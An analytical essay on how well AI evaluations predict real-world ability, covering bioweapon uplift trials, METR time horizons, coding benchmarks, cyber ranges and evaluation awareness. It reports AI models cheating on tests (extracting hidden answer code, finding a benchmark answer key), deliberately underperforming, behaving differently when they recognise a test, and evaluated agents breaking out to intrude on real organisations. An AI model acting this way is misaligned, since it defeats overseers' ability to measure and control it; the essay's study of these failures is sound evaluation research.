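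The observations are more useful than the counts. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The text-only version seemed to fix this, but its answers were so long that volunteers lost time reading them. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that such studies should record where a model helps or misleads people, and that aiming for statistical significance doesn't make sense. Their observations can suggest why a model helps, but a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how much it helps.

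AI developers have run trials with trained biologists, who are a more likely source of danger than novices if SecureBio is right about who will attack first. But the best-known trials measured written answers. In OpenAI's 2024 study, GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for 50 biologists with PhDs and by 0.25 for 50 students. Neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic reported an uplift of 1.97 for experts on a written task about reconstructing a virus in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5. In its 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, experts with a model scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for experts with only the internet, and even the best plans were not fully workable.

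These trials show that experts can gain from models too, at least on paper. They don't show how many more experts would succeed in a laboratory, and readers can't always tell what the scores mean. For example, Epoch AI found that Anthropic's threshold for serious risk in a trial of Claude Opus 4 was five times the score of people with only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so people using the model would have had to score 125% to reach the threshold. Anthropic didn't say in its system card whether scores could exceed 100%.

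### Why was the gain smaller in the laboratory?

#### The trial was small

Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. They would have needed about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

Chance doesn't easily explain the whole gap between the written tests and the laboratory, though. If accuracy starts at 5%, Zhang and colleagues' odds ratio means that models multiplied correct answers by about 3.6, with an interval from 2.4 to 5.3. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate is 1.4. The effect on the written tests was therefore about 2.5 times the effect in the laboratory. The 95% range for that figure is roughly 1.2 to 5 if the two estimates are independent, so the gap is probably real but could be small.

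#### The main outcome was too hard

Only nine people completed the core tasks, and the main outcome does not show how far the other 144 got. A model could have brought many of them closer to success without changing that outcome. Hong and colleagues therefore split the tasks into steps, and found that the group with models was ahead at 21 of 22. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because people must pass each step of a task to reach the next, so an early lead tends to carry over. When the researchers analysed the furthest step each person reached, the probability that models helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

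So the main outcome probably did hide some uplift. But growing cells wasn't too hard, since more than half of the participants working without models managed it. The odds ratio for that task was about 1.8, well below the 4.16 from the written tests, although its margin of error is wide.

Romero-Severson and colleagues had the opposite problem. Most of their volunteers finished without a model, which left little room for improvement, so they recommend tasks that hardly anyone can complete without AI. Hardly anyone in Hong and colleagues' trial succeeded without AI, but hardly anyone succeeded with it either, so the result was still hard to interpret. Pilot studies with novices are the obvious way to find a task between these extremes, but they take time and money, and Hong and colleagues overestimated how many people would succeed even after running pilots.

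#### Written tests leave out manual skill

Sceptics of AI-enabled bioweapons would expect this explanation, and some evidence fits it. Both groups called YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone work is the best substitute for being taught in person.

The results by task fit it less well. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on careful handling and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Many people managed it without models, and people with models did it about six days sooner on average. Assembling DNA depends more on choosing the right sequences and materials, which is the kind of problem that computer-based tests cover, but models didn't raise the success rate for that task. They often gave people the wrong sequences and materials, so people with models asked for materials sooner but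 were no quicker to ask for the right ones.

If manual skill were the main obstacle, models should have helped more with the DNA than with the cells. Epoch AI had also suspected that people overstate the importance of manual skill, because expert virologists don't seem to rank it far above other obstacles.

#### Novices use models badly

Novices may not know what to ask a model, or may not notice when its answer is wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the best models usually scored higher alone than novices did with help from models, so the novices would often have done better by copying a model's answers. On LAB-Bench, for example, the best model got 60.5% right, while novices using models got 42.2%.

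In the laboratory, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of a failed experiment might have given the model more information than a beginner's description. However, Hong and colleagues point out that people who used models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. This is weak evidence that heavier use didn't help, because the odds ratio was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, which is compatible with a large benefit. People who are struggling also probably ask more questions, which would hide a benefit.

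Both studies tested novices, so poor use of the models alone can't explain the difference between them unless laboratory work requires more skill in using a model than answering questions does. That is plausible, because a test question states the problem, while someone whose cells are dying has to work out which details to mention. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants also had experience testing language models.

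#### The internet is a better rival in the laboratory

The choice of tasks may matter as much as any of these. The VCT was designed to have questions that nobody could answer by searching the internet, so people with only the internet were bound to do badly and models had plenty of room to help. Hong and colleagues' tasks are common procedures, with videos and written guides that anyone can find. Models also made no clear difference in the virology task where everyone had the right paper. A real weapon project would include steps of both kinds, and how much a model helped would depend on which steps people get stuck on.

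### Experiments that could separate the explanations

| Explanation | Change to the trial | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few people | Repeat the same trial with about 500 people | The uplift on paper and in the laboratory turn out to be similar |
| Main outcome too hard | Allow more time, or use an easier main outcome | Uplift in completed work grows |
| Missing manual skill | Give half of each group a practical course first | Models help people who took the course more than the others |
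| Poor use of models | Train half of the model group on laboratory problems, with photographs | Trained users gain much more than the rest |
| Internet a good substitute | Add harmless tasks with no good public guides | Models help mainly with those tasks |

One trial could include both the third and fourth changes. But detecting that a course changes a model's effect would take about four times as many participants as detecting an effect of the same size in a simple comparison.

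A cheaper addition would be to give every participant a written test on the same tasks, to be taken with their own group's tools. Zhang and colleagues studied different people and tasks from Hong and colleagues, so their results can't show whether the people who answer well are the ones who later succeed in the laboratory. A trial that measured both written answers and laboratory performance would also provide data for the correlates of uplift that SecureBio proposes. Hong and colleagues already recorded their participants' chats with the models, which could show whether a failed experiment followed a wrong answer, a poorly phrased question or good advice carried out badly.

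### What the gap means for decisions about release

A high score on a written biology test isn't enough to show that a model would make novices dangerous. The models in Hong and colleagues' trial included some of the best available in mid-2025 and had outscored virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), yet they probably less than doubled novices' success rate in the laboratory.

The gap is more encouraging when the written tests are used to rule danger out, because it suggests that they err towards false alarms. If a model can't answer questions about why an experiment failed, it seems unlikely to guide a beginner through one. But Hong and colleagues chose models with high scores, so their trial can't show whether low-scoring models are harmless. Checking that would require a laboratory trial with a model that fails the VCT. A low score is also of little practical use to developers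 now. *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, places its model among the highest scorers on the VCT.

The laboratory trial doesn't rule out danger by itself either. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate gives a probability of about 13% that models at least double a novice's success on a typical task. If a doubling counts as dangerous, safeguards are worth having whenever missing a danger would be more than about eight times as bad as the burden of the safeguards, which is probably true for biological weapons.

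The trial also simplifies a real attack, in some ways making success easier and in others harder. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't need to buy anything in secret or combine the steps into a single project, which made their task easier than an attacker's. But they had only eight weeks, a few hours a day, and less reason to persist than someone determined to cause harm. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, partly because later models and better tools could help novices more.

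## Do software and cyber evaluations predict performance on real work and real systems?

Test scores are easier to compare with real work in software than in biology, because people do software work every day and checking it doesn't require a laboratory. Cyber evaluations are closer to biology in this respect, because evaluators can't let an AI system attack companies that haven't agreed.

### How METR measures a time horizon

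METR, a research non-profit, measures AI systems' skill at software by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure.

METR began with 170 tasks. One of the shortest is identifying which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. One of the longer ones is speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, which takes eight hours. METR timed professionals on most of the tasks and defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times, and a program scored the results.

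AI systems succeed less often at longer tasks, so Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to each system's results:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task and β is how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is 50%, so h is the time horizon. For OpenAI's o3, h was about 110 minutes.

A system that fails half the time isn't much use for most work. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons were four to six times shorter at 80% success than at 50%. If o3's was five times shorter, β is about 0.86, and the curve gives a horizon of 22 minutes at 80% success and less than 4 minutes at 95%. The 95% figure depends more on the shape of the curve than on data, because they had too few tasks to measure horizons at that level with confidence.

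The curve also assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using the 228 tasks in a later version of METR's suite. Human time hardly predicted how difficult a task was for AI when the task took people between 2 and 30 minutes, but the assumption was nearly right for shorter and longer tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

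They also found that repeated runs of the same task add less information than independent runs would. When one system tried one task several times, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. The time a task takes people was still a good predictor of its difficulty across the whole suite. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that this relationship holds for tasks that take people more than 30 hours, the maximum in the suite.

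### One model, three time horizons

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it treated the runs with cheating.

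| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The interval of 5 to 40 hours describes sampling error under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure. Changing the rule multiplies the estimate by at least 24, to nearly seven times the top of that interval. More tasks and runs would narrow the interval, but they wouldn't settle which rule is right. The structural error from choosing the wrong rule could be much larger than the sampling error, and a reader who saw only "11.3 hours (5 to 40)" couldn't tell. Discarding the runs with cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the second interval is so wide.

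The best rule depends on what the score is for. An employer who wants working software has reason to count cheating as failure. Even then, 11.3 hours may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. For someone worried about cyberattacks, finding a hole in the test environment is evidence of hacking skill, which counting it as failure would hide. But finding such a hole doesn't justify crediting the model with 270 hours of software engineering.

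METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems. So the time horizon, which was meant to inform this judgement, contributed little to it. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result.

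### Whose hours does the horizon count?

The professionals whom METR timed know the field but not the particular project. Kwa and colleagues compared such outsiders with maintainers, the developers who look after a project's code, on a small set of METR's own software problems. The outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long. AI systems did about as well as the outsiders' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. If the same ratio held for longer tasks, a maintainer would need between about 40 minutes and 2 hours 15 minutes for work that takes an outsider 11.3 hours.

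This may explain much of a gap that Ramez Naam describes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. From data that Google and OpenAI published on how often AI succeeds at tasks inside their companies, Naam calculates that AI reaches 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. If company researchers are 5 to 18 times as fast as METR's outsiders, a factor of between 2 and 8 remains unexplained. That is still large, but the comparison is rough, because Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and the benchmark figures are extrapolated from a general index of AI ability, not measured on METR's tasks.

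Tests that a program can score also leave out work that requires judgement. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the system is working. Among tasks of equal length, systems did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), included some more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

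### Do AI tools make developers faster?

A randomised trial can directly measure the effect of AI on real work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 developers working on open-source projects they had known for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks they intended to do, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each one. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%).

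At the time, the best models working without human help could solve 40% to 52% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. These results are compatible because they measure different things. A task that takes an outsider five hours might take someone who knows the project between 17 minutes and an hour. It could easily take longer than that to explain the task to an AI system, wait for the code and check it. A test score therefore can't predict time saved unless evaluators also know how fast the user works without AI.

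METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, and reported the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had been in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new developers (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero effect. The change between the trials is more informative, because sampling error would produce one that large only about 2% of the time if the first trial's estimate and the later one for returning developers were independent.

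The second trial probably understates the benefit. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to give up AI for half their work, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they withheld some tasks for the same reason. Suppose AI halves the time for a third of tasks and makes no difference to the rest, so the true average saving is 17%. If developers withhold half the tasks that AI helps with, the measured saving will be only 10%, and collecting more tasks won't correct the error. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people less willing to work without AI. METR calls the data only very weak evidence about how much the effect has changed.

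Surveys cost less than trials, but the first trial showed that people's answers can be far wrong. In METR's May 2026 survey (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's staff gave lower estimates of the change in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

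### Would maintainers accept the code?

SWE-bench Verified counts a problem as solved if the code passes automated tests, but in a real project a maintainer must also accept the code. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three projects in the benchmark to review 296 pieces of code that AI models from mid-2024 to late 2025 had written for 95 problems. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written the code.

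The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with each other or change their minds, so METR divided the AI systems' acceptance rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still 24.2 percentage points below the test score on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Roughly half of the code that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

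The standard error leaves out uncertainty about the 68%. With 47 human solutions, the 95% interval for that figure runs from about 55% to 81%. METR reports a gap of 34.9 points without the adjustment, and the two gaps imply that the systems averaged about 58% on the tests and 23% with maintainers. Dividing 23% by 0.55 or 0.81 instead of 0.68 gives a gap of about 16 or 30 points. The tests clearly overstate acceptance, but the amount could be several points above or below 24.2.

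METR's evidence that the gap is growing is weaker. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

Human developers usually revise their code after a review, but the AI systems had no chance to do so, so METR doesn't claim that the systems were incapable of writing acceptable code. The maintainers rejected some code because it didn't solve the problem or broke something else, and some because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. An attacker wouldn't care about conventions, so the test score may be a better measure of danger than the acceptance rate.

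Automated tests can also reject correct solutions because, as OpenAI points out, developers often write them to check one particular change. METR had maintainers review code that had failed the tests, and found wrongly rejected solutions for only one of 27 problems. This suggests that wrongful rejections were uncommon in these three projects, but 27 problems are too few to show that they are rare across the benchmark.

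### Simulated customers

Many agent tests also replace the people an agent would deal with by simulated ones. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, simulated customers made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. *Measurement Without Validity* reports that they also asked more questions and were more polite than real people. The 9-point variation in the Seshadri study is between simulators, so it does not measure how much simulated customers differ from real ones.

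Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Suppose an agent succeeds on 40% of hard tasks and 60% of moderate ones with real customers, but on 30% and 70% with simulated customers. If there are equal numbers of hard and moderate tasks, both averages are 50%. An evaluator who compared only the averages would conclude that the simulator was accurate, although it was off by 10 points on both types of task.

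*Measurement Without Validity* reports that among real customers, speakers of African American Vernacular English had lower success rates than speakers of Standard American English, and that the simulations matched the first group's results less well. These differences grew with age. A cyber evaluation that used simulated employees, for example to test whether an agent can deceive them, would need a similar check against real people, because an unusually polite simulated employee may also be unusually easy to fool.

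### What logs show that scores don't

The log of an agent's run records its instructions, its actions and the responses it received. METR had to examine these logs to find GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (May 2026) that nobody should trust a score without reading the logs.

The researchers studied τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent answers a simulated airline customer, looks up bookings and has to follow company policy. They searched the logs of 13 models for tasks that almost no model passed and for tasks on which better models did worse. Two language models then judged whether each result should have counted as correct, and the researchers checked the tasks by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had official answers that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions,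 and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

Kirgis and colleagues scored models by the probability that they succeed at a task five times in a row. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that the models scored only about 2% on those tasks. Removing hard but fair tasks would also raise the average, so the result depends on the accuracy of the manual checks. Another group had found many of the same errors, which supports those checks.

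Their search was designed to find tasks on which scores were too low, so it would miss tasks that are too easy, such as those that do-nothing agents passed in what appears to be the same test. The corrected score is better than the original but may still be inaccurate.

Kirgis and colleagues also list errors that other evaluators found in logs. A scoring bug in HCAST, which supplies many of METR's tasks, lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. Web-browsing agents found benchmark datasets online. Some evaluators recorded refusals as failures, which matters for cyber tests because a model that refuses to attack may still be able to.

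Two models with similar scores can also behave differently. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same on the corrected airline tasks, but customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break company policy about four times as often.

Kirgis and colleagues disagree with the objection that only results matter and an unexpected shortcut is therefore as good as any other success. They reply that a test is supposed to predict what a system will do elsewhere, and a shortcut may work only in the test. This is right for most software work, but in tests of dangerous capabilities, a shortcut that bypasses the test's own security may predict what the system will do elsewhere better than the rest of the result does.

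### A company network without defenders

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. It tests whether a model can combine different skills over a long attack, which separate capture-the-flag tasks don't. The network has no active defenders or defensive tools, and models aren't penalised for actions that would set off an alarm.

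Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs, and a later version did so in 6 of 10. It is tempting to conclude that the later version is twice as good. Fisher's exact test asks how often such a difference would arise by chance. If the versions are equally good, the nine successes are equally likely to fall on any nine of the 20 runs, which allows 167,960 combinations. In 31,060 of them, or 18.5%, the earlier version gets three successes or fewer. Counting equally large differences in the other direction gives

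p ≈ 2 × 0.185 = 0.37

so the test gives no good reason to reject the assumption that the versions are equally good. The 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65% for the first version's success rate and from 26% to 88% for the second's. Reliably detecting a true difference between 30% and 60% would take more than 40 runs of each version.

But whatever the p-value, one success is enough to show that a model can complete the attack, provided the log confirms that the model didn't use a fault in the simulation. The first version's three successes may matter more than any difference between the versions when deciding whether Mythos Preview needs safeguards.

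The network has no defenders, but how much the success rate matters depends on how real defenders would respond. If runs are independent, an attacker who succeeds in 30% of runs has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, and one who succeeds in 60% of runs has a 99% chance. If a security team notices the first failed attempt and shuts the attacker out, those chances fall to at most 30% and 60%.

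Failures on such a network depend on how much computing the evaluators pay for. Kirgis and colleagues cite work in which each tenfold increase in the amount of text cybersecurity agents could process improved their performance by roughly the same amount. A model that gets stuck on a small budget may get further for an attacker who spends ten times as much.

### Did anyone predict the intrusions of 2026?

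In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR reported the next month that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April.

Evaluators usually lack confirmed real-world outcomes such as these intrusions. Like a completed run on AISI's network, each intrusion shows that something is possible, in this case that agents can get past the existing defences of at least some organisations. The intrusions don't give a success rate, because nobody has published a count of all the real systems that agents tried and failed to enter.

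Whether the intrusions discredit earlier tests depends on what people concluded from those tests at the time. METR had judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a "low-risk incremental improvement" in its ability to automate AI research and to replicate itself outside human control. In its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said the model would not fully automate AI research. METR was also reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported overt misbehaviour by the model, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice more worrying tendencies too. In February, OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in its cyber risk category as a precaution.

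| Earlier judgement | What the intrusions show about it |
|---|---|
| Models won't fully automate AI research or replicate outside human control | Very little, because a break-in is neither of these |
| A model may have a high level of cyber capability | They make this more probable |
| A model can complete an attack on an undefended network | They add that agents can also enter some real systems |
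| OpenAI would notice more worrying tendencies | Some evidence against it |
| Agents under evaluation can't reach outside systems | It was false in these cases |

The fourth judgement held up worst of those that METR or OpenAI stated openly. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. However, METR had based its judgement mainly on how OpenAI monitored models in everyday internal use, and the attack came from an evaluation. The last judgement was an assumption behind the tests rather than a conclusion from them. It concerns the security of the test environment, so a test of skill can't support it.

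METR reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited faults in tests, but it didn't predict a break-in. In August, it concluded that the agents in July had apparently attacked mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored. This makes the June report seem like a warning in hindsight, but singling it out because of what happened in July ignores every other report of cheating that wasn't followed by an intrusion.

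The same mistake can make tests look worse than they are. Suppose evaluators make 50 judgements that a system is safe enough, each with a 2% chance of being followed by an incident. The chance of at least one incident is then 64%, even if all the estimates were correct. A critic who discusses only the judgement that preceded the incident will make the method seem unreliable, while a defender who lists only the others can make it seem reliable.

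A fair check would include every judgement made before a fixed date, along with what would have shown it to be wrong. Evaluators could also run their suites on the models that carried out the intrusions, with the tools and budget those models had at the time. If a suite's results would clear one of them, the suite has missed a model known to be capable. Models with no known intrusion are less useful for measuring false alarms, since some may be just as capable but never have had the opportunity.

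## Why can a calibration that held for one model fail for the next?

A test suite that detects the models behind the 2026 intrusions may still miss later models. Economists had a similar problem with equations that forecast well until a government based policy on them.

Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued in 1976 that the relations economists estimate from past data depend on how people make decisions, and that people decide differently when policy changes. A relation may therefore change just when a government tries to use it. One of his examples is the Phillips curve, the tendency for output and employment to be high when inflation is high. In simplified form, his model implies

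output above trend = a × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose a is 0.5 and people expect 2% inflation. In a year with 4% inflation, firms mistake part of the general rise in prices for extra demand for their own goods, and output is 1% above trend. A government that looked only at past data might aim for 4% inflation every year. But once people expect 4%, output returns to trend.

Lucas accepted that such equations forecast well in the short term, partly because forecasters kept adjusting them in response to recent errors, but he objected to using them to compare policies.

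Lucas's argument applies to a dangerous-capability test only if developers respond to its results. A developer who knows that a score above 70 will trigger costly safeguards can change the training data, the effort put into elicitation, or the version submitted for testing. The relation between score and danger that held before the rule may then no longer hold. Lucas also noted that changes in technology can make a relation drift, which can happen even if developers don't respond to the results. A calibration may therefore fail for a new AI model simply because the model works differently.

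Lucas's argument doesn't show how large the change will be. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, measured it for small models of the US economy, using known changes in Federal Reserve policy. Their tests rejected stability for models built to meet Lucas's criticism, but not for the older type he had criticised. A search for breaks at any date found evidence of instability in both types. They concluded that economists should test every model for stability before using it to judge policy. Evaluators can likewise test a calibration before relying on it, but they need a different check for each way it can break.

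### Higher scores without more ability

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. A developer can raise a score by training on material similar to the test, even without using the test's own questions. Developers can also choose what to submit. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the company's Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

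A gap between scores and usefulness can arise even when no developer plans to cheat. In the simulated market built by Dave and colleagues, the gap appears when a benchmark rewards a different mix of abilities than users need and developers learn that working on the benchmark is the faster way to raise scores. The simulated developers also publish only their best score so far. If a score is typically off by 3 points, the best of ten runs will be about 4.6 points too high on average, even if the model never improves.

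A developer that wants a low score could train its model to refuse or forget the test's questions, and the model might still be able to help with closely related ones.

Evaluators can look for both problems by writing fresh questions of the same kind and giving old and new models both sets. Here is an invented example:

| Model | Published questions | Fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | 48% |
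| New | 80% | 62% |

The new model gained 30 points on the published questions but only 14 on the fresh ones, so 16 points of the gain didn't carry over. SecureBio also recommends canary strings, which are unique strings of characters that test makers put in their files to help reveal whether a model was trained on those files. Neither method would catch a developer who trained a model on the general style of the questions, because the fresh questions share that style. To detect that, evaluators would need to test the model in a different format or on real work.

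### How far is a score below the model's ability?

Weak elicitation makes a test score a lower bound on a model's true ability, and the gap between the two can differ from model to model. Suppose the usual prompts bring out 90% of one model's ability. Evaluators who consider an ability of 60 dangerous then set the limit at a score of 54. If the same prompts bring out only 60% of the next model's ability, a model with a true ability of 75 will score 45 and stay under the limit.

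*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found such a problem when measuring how well models can tell tests from ordinary use. It showed each model records of both and asked which was which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random ordinary one, so guessing scores 0.5. Earlier researchers had used the same five questions, selected for GPT-4.1, on every model. Those questions underestimated other models' scores by up to 0.08, even though the best and worst of the 12 models differed by only 0.13.

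The wording of a single question could matter far more. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motive behind an interaction, it identified at most 5% of the records from two benchmarks as tests, but it identified more than 89% of the same records when they asked where the interaction came from.

They therefore chose questions separately for each model, using a fifth of the records, and checked a sample of models on records they had held back. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities can likewise redo their elicitation for each model. They can also increase the effort in steps, for example tenfold each time. If the score rises from 40 to 48 to 55, it is probably still well below what the model can do. A rise from 40 to 48 to 49 is more reassuring, although a new method might raise the score further.

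### Systems that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of some runs. OpenAI, working with Apollo, later examined the training of its o3 model. During one stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was being tested for alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) rose from 2% to 20.6%. That stage included no alignment tests, so training on them did not cause the rise.

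More recent measurements differ widely, partly because they count different things:

| Measure | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Telling test records from ordinary ones when asked, 12 models | 0.76 to 0.89 (guessing is 0.5) | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.7 mentions being tested, one alignment evaluation | About 9% of records | Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential* |
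| Internal signs of recognition in Anthropic's research, coding benchmark | About 26% of problems | Vishwarupe and colleagues |
| The same signs, real conversations | Under 1% | Vishwarupe and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol mentions being tested for alignment | 16% of samples | Forkast, a news site |

Counting how often models mention being tested gives a lower bound on how often they recognise a test, because they can recognise one without mentioning it. Asking them directly gives something closer to an upper bound, if they answer honestly. But the figures in the first row also depend on which records the models judge. All the models that Li and colleagues checked for this found conversations written by Claude models to be more like ordinary use than other conversations.

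A fall in the stated rate is hard to interpret. Forkast gives 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5, so the rate fell by more than half. In one of OpenAI's tests, the share of runs in which o3's written reasoning considered how it might be graded or monitored fell from 54.9% to 2.7% after later training. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the model had stopped reasoning this way or had only stopped writing it down.

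Models also differ in how much recognising a test changes their behaviour. OpenAI and Apollo found that models took more covert actions when reasoning about being tested was suppressed, and fewer when it was inserted. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study of open-weight models in which similar changes had at most small effects. A correction estimated on one model therefore can't safely be applied to another. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo said it could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6's alignment, partly because the model showed strong recognition of tests.

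Most of this evidence concerns how models behave rather than what they can do. But some models have deliberately underperformed in staged tests where a high score would have led to restrictions on them, so recognizing a test could distort capability scores too.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how much depends on whether a system recognises tests. A coding system starts with a 50% chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned one writes insecure code in 1% of tasks. If the system passes 1,000 tests, the chance that it is misaligned falls below 1 in 20,000. This assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. The table extends the example to a misaligned system that always behaves well in tests it recognises.

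| Tests the system recognises | Chance that a misaligned system passes all 1,000 | Chance that a system that passed is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 37% | 27% |
| 99% | 90% | 47% |
| All | 100% | 50% |

To detect the problem, evaluators can present the same task in a form that looks like a test and in one that looks like ordinary use. Vishwarupe and colleagues call the difference in behaviour the evaluation differential:

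evaluation differential = rate in test-like conditions − rate in ordinary conditions

An average over tests and ordinary use can't show how much a model's behavior differs between them. A model that behaves badly in every test and never in ordinary use has the same average as one that behaves badly half the time in both. In another example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, which is below a limit of 10%. If that rate is 20 percentage points lower than in ordinary use, the model schemes 25% of the time in ordinary use.

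Some tasks have no ordinary version, because only testers give them to models. The UK AI Security Institute addresses part of this problem in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). It collected records of its staff's everyday use of a coding agent so that it could tell whether the task or the test environment made a model suspect it was being tested. Evaluators can make an environment more realistic, but suspicion caused by a high-stakes task may be unavoidable.

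### Routes that the test never included

A new system may reach an outcome in a way the test didn't cover. BrowseComp, for example, is meant to measure skill at finding information on the web, and Claude Opus 4.6 used that skill to get around the test. Vishwarupe and colleagues recount that the model inferred from the style of the questions that they came from a benchmark, guessed which one, found the answer key and used it.

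Trials that measure how well a model advises people have a similar weakness. Suppose people advised by a model succeed 7% of the time, and the next model gives no better advice but can also use tools to do the work itself, with a 20% chance of success. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.93 × 0.80) ≈ 26%

A trial of advice alone would still give 7%, however many people took part.

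The tools available to a model can also change when a company builds a product around it. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) states that its results describe models in the configurations its researchers tested, not complete products. Evaluators can look for new routes to a goal by giving a system all the tools its users will have, specifying the goal but not the method, and reading the logs. They may still miss a route that depends on a tool released later.

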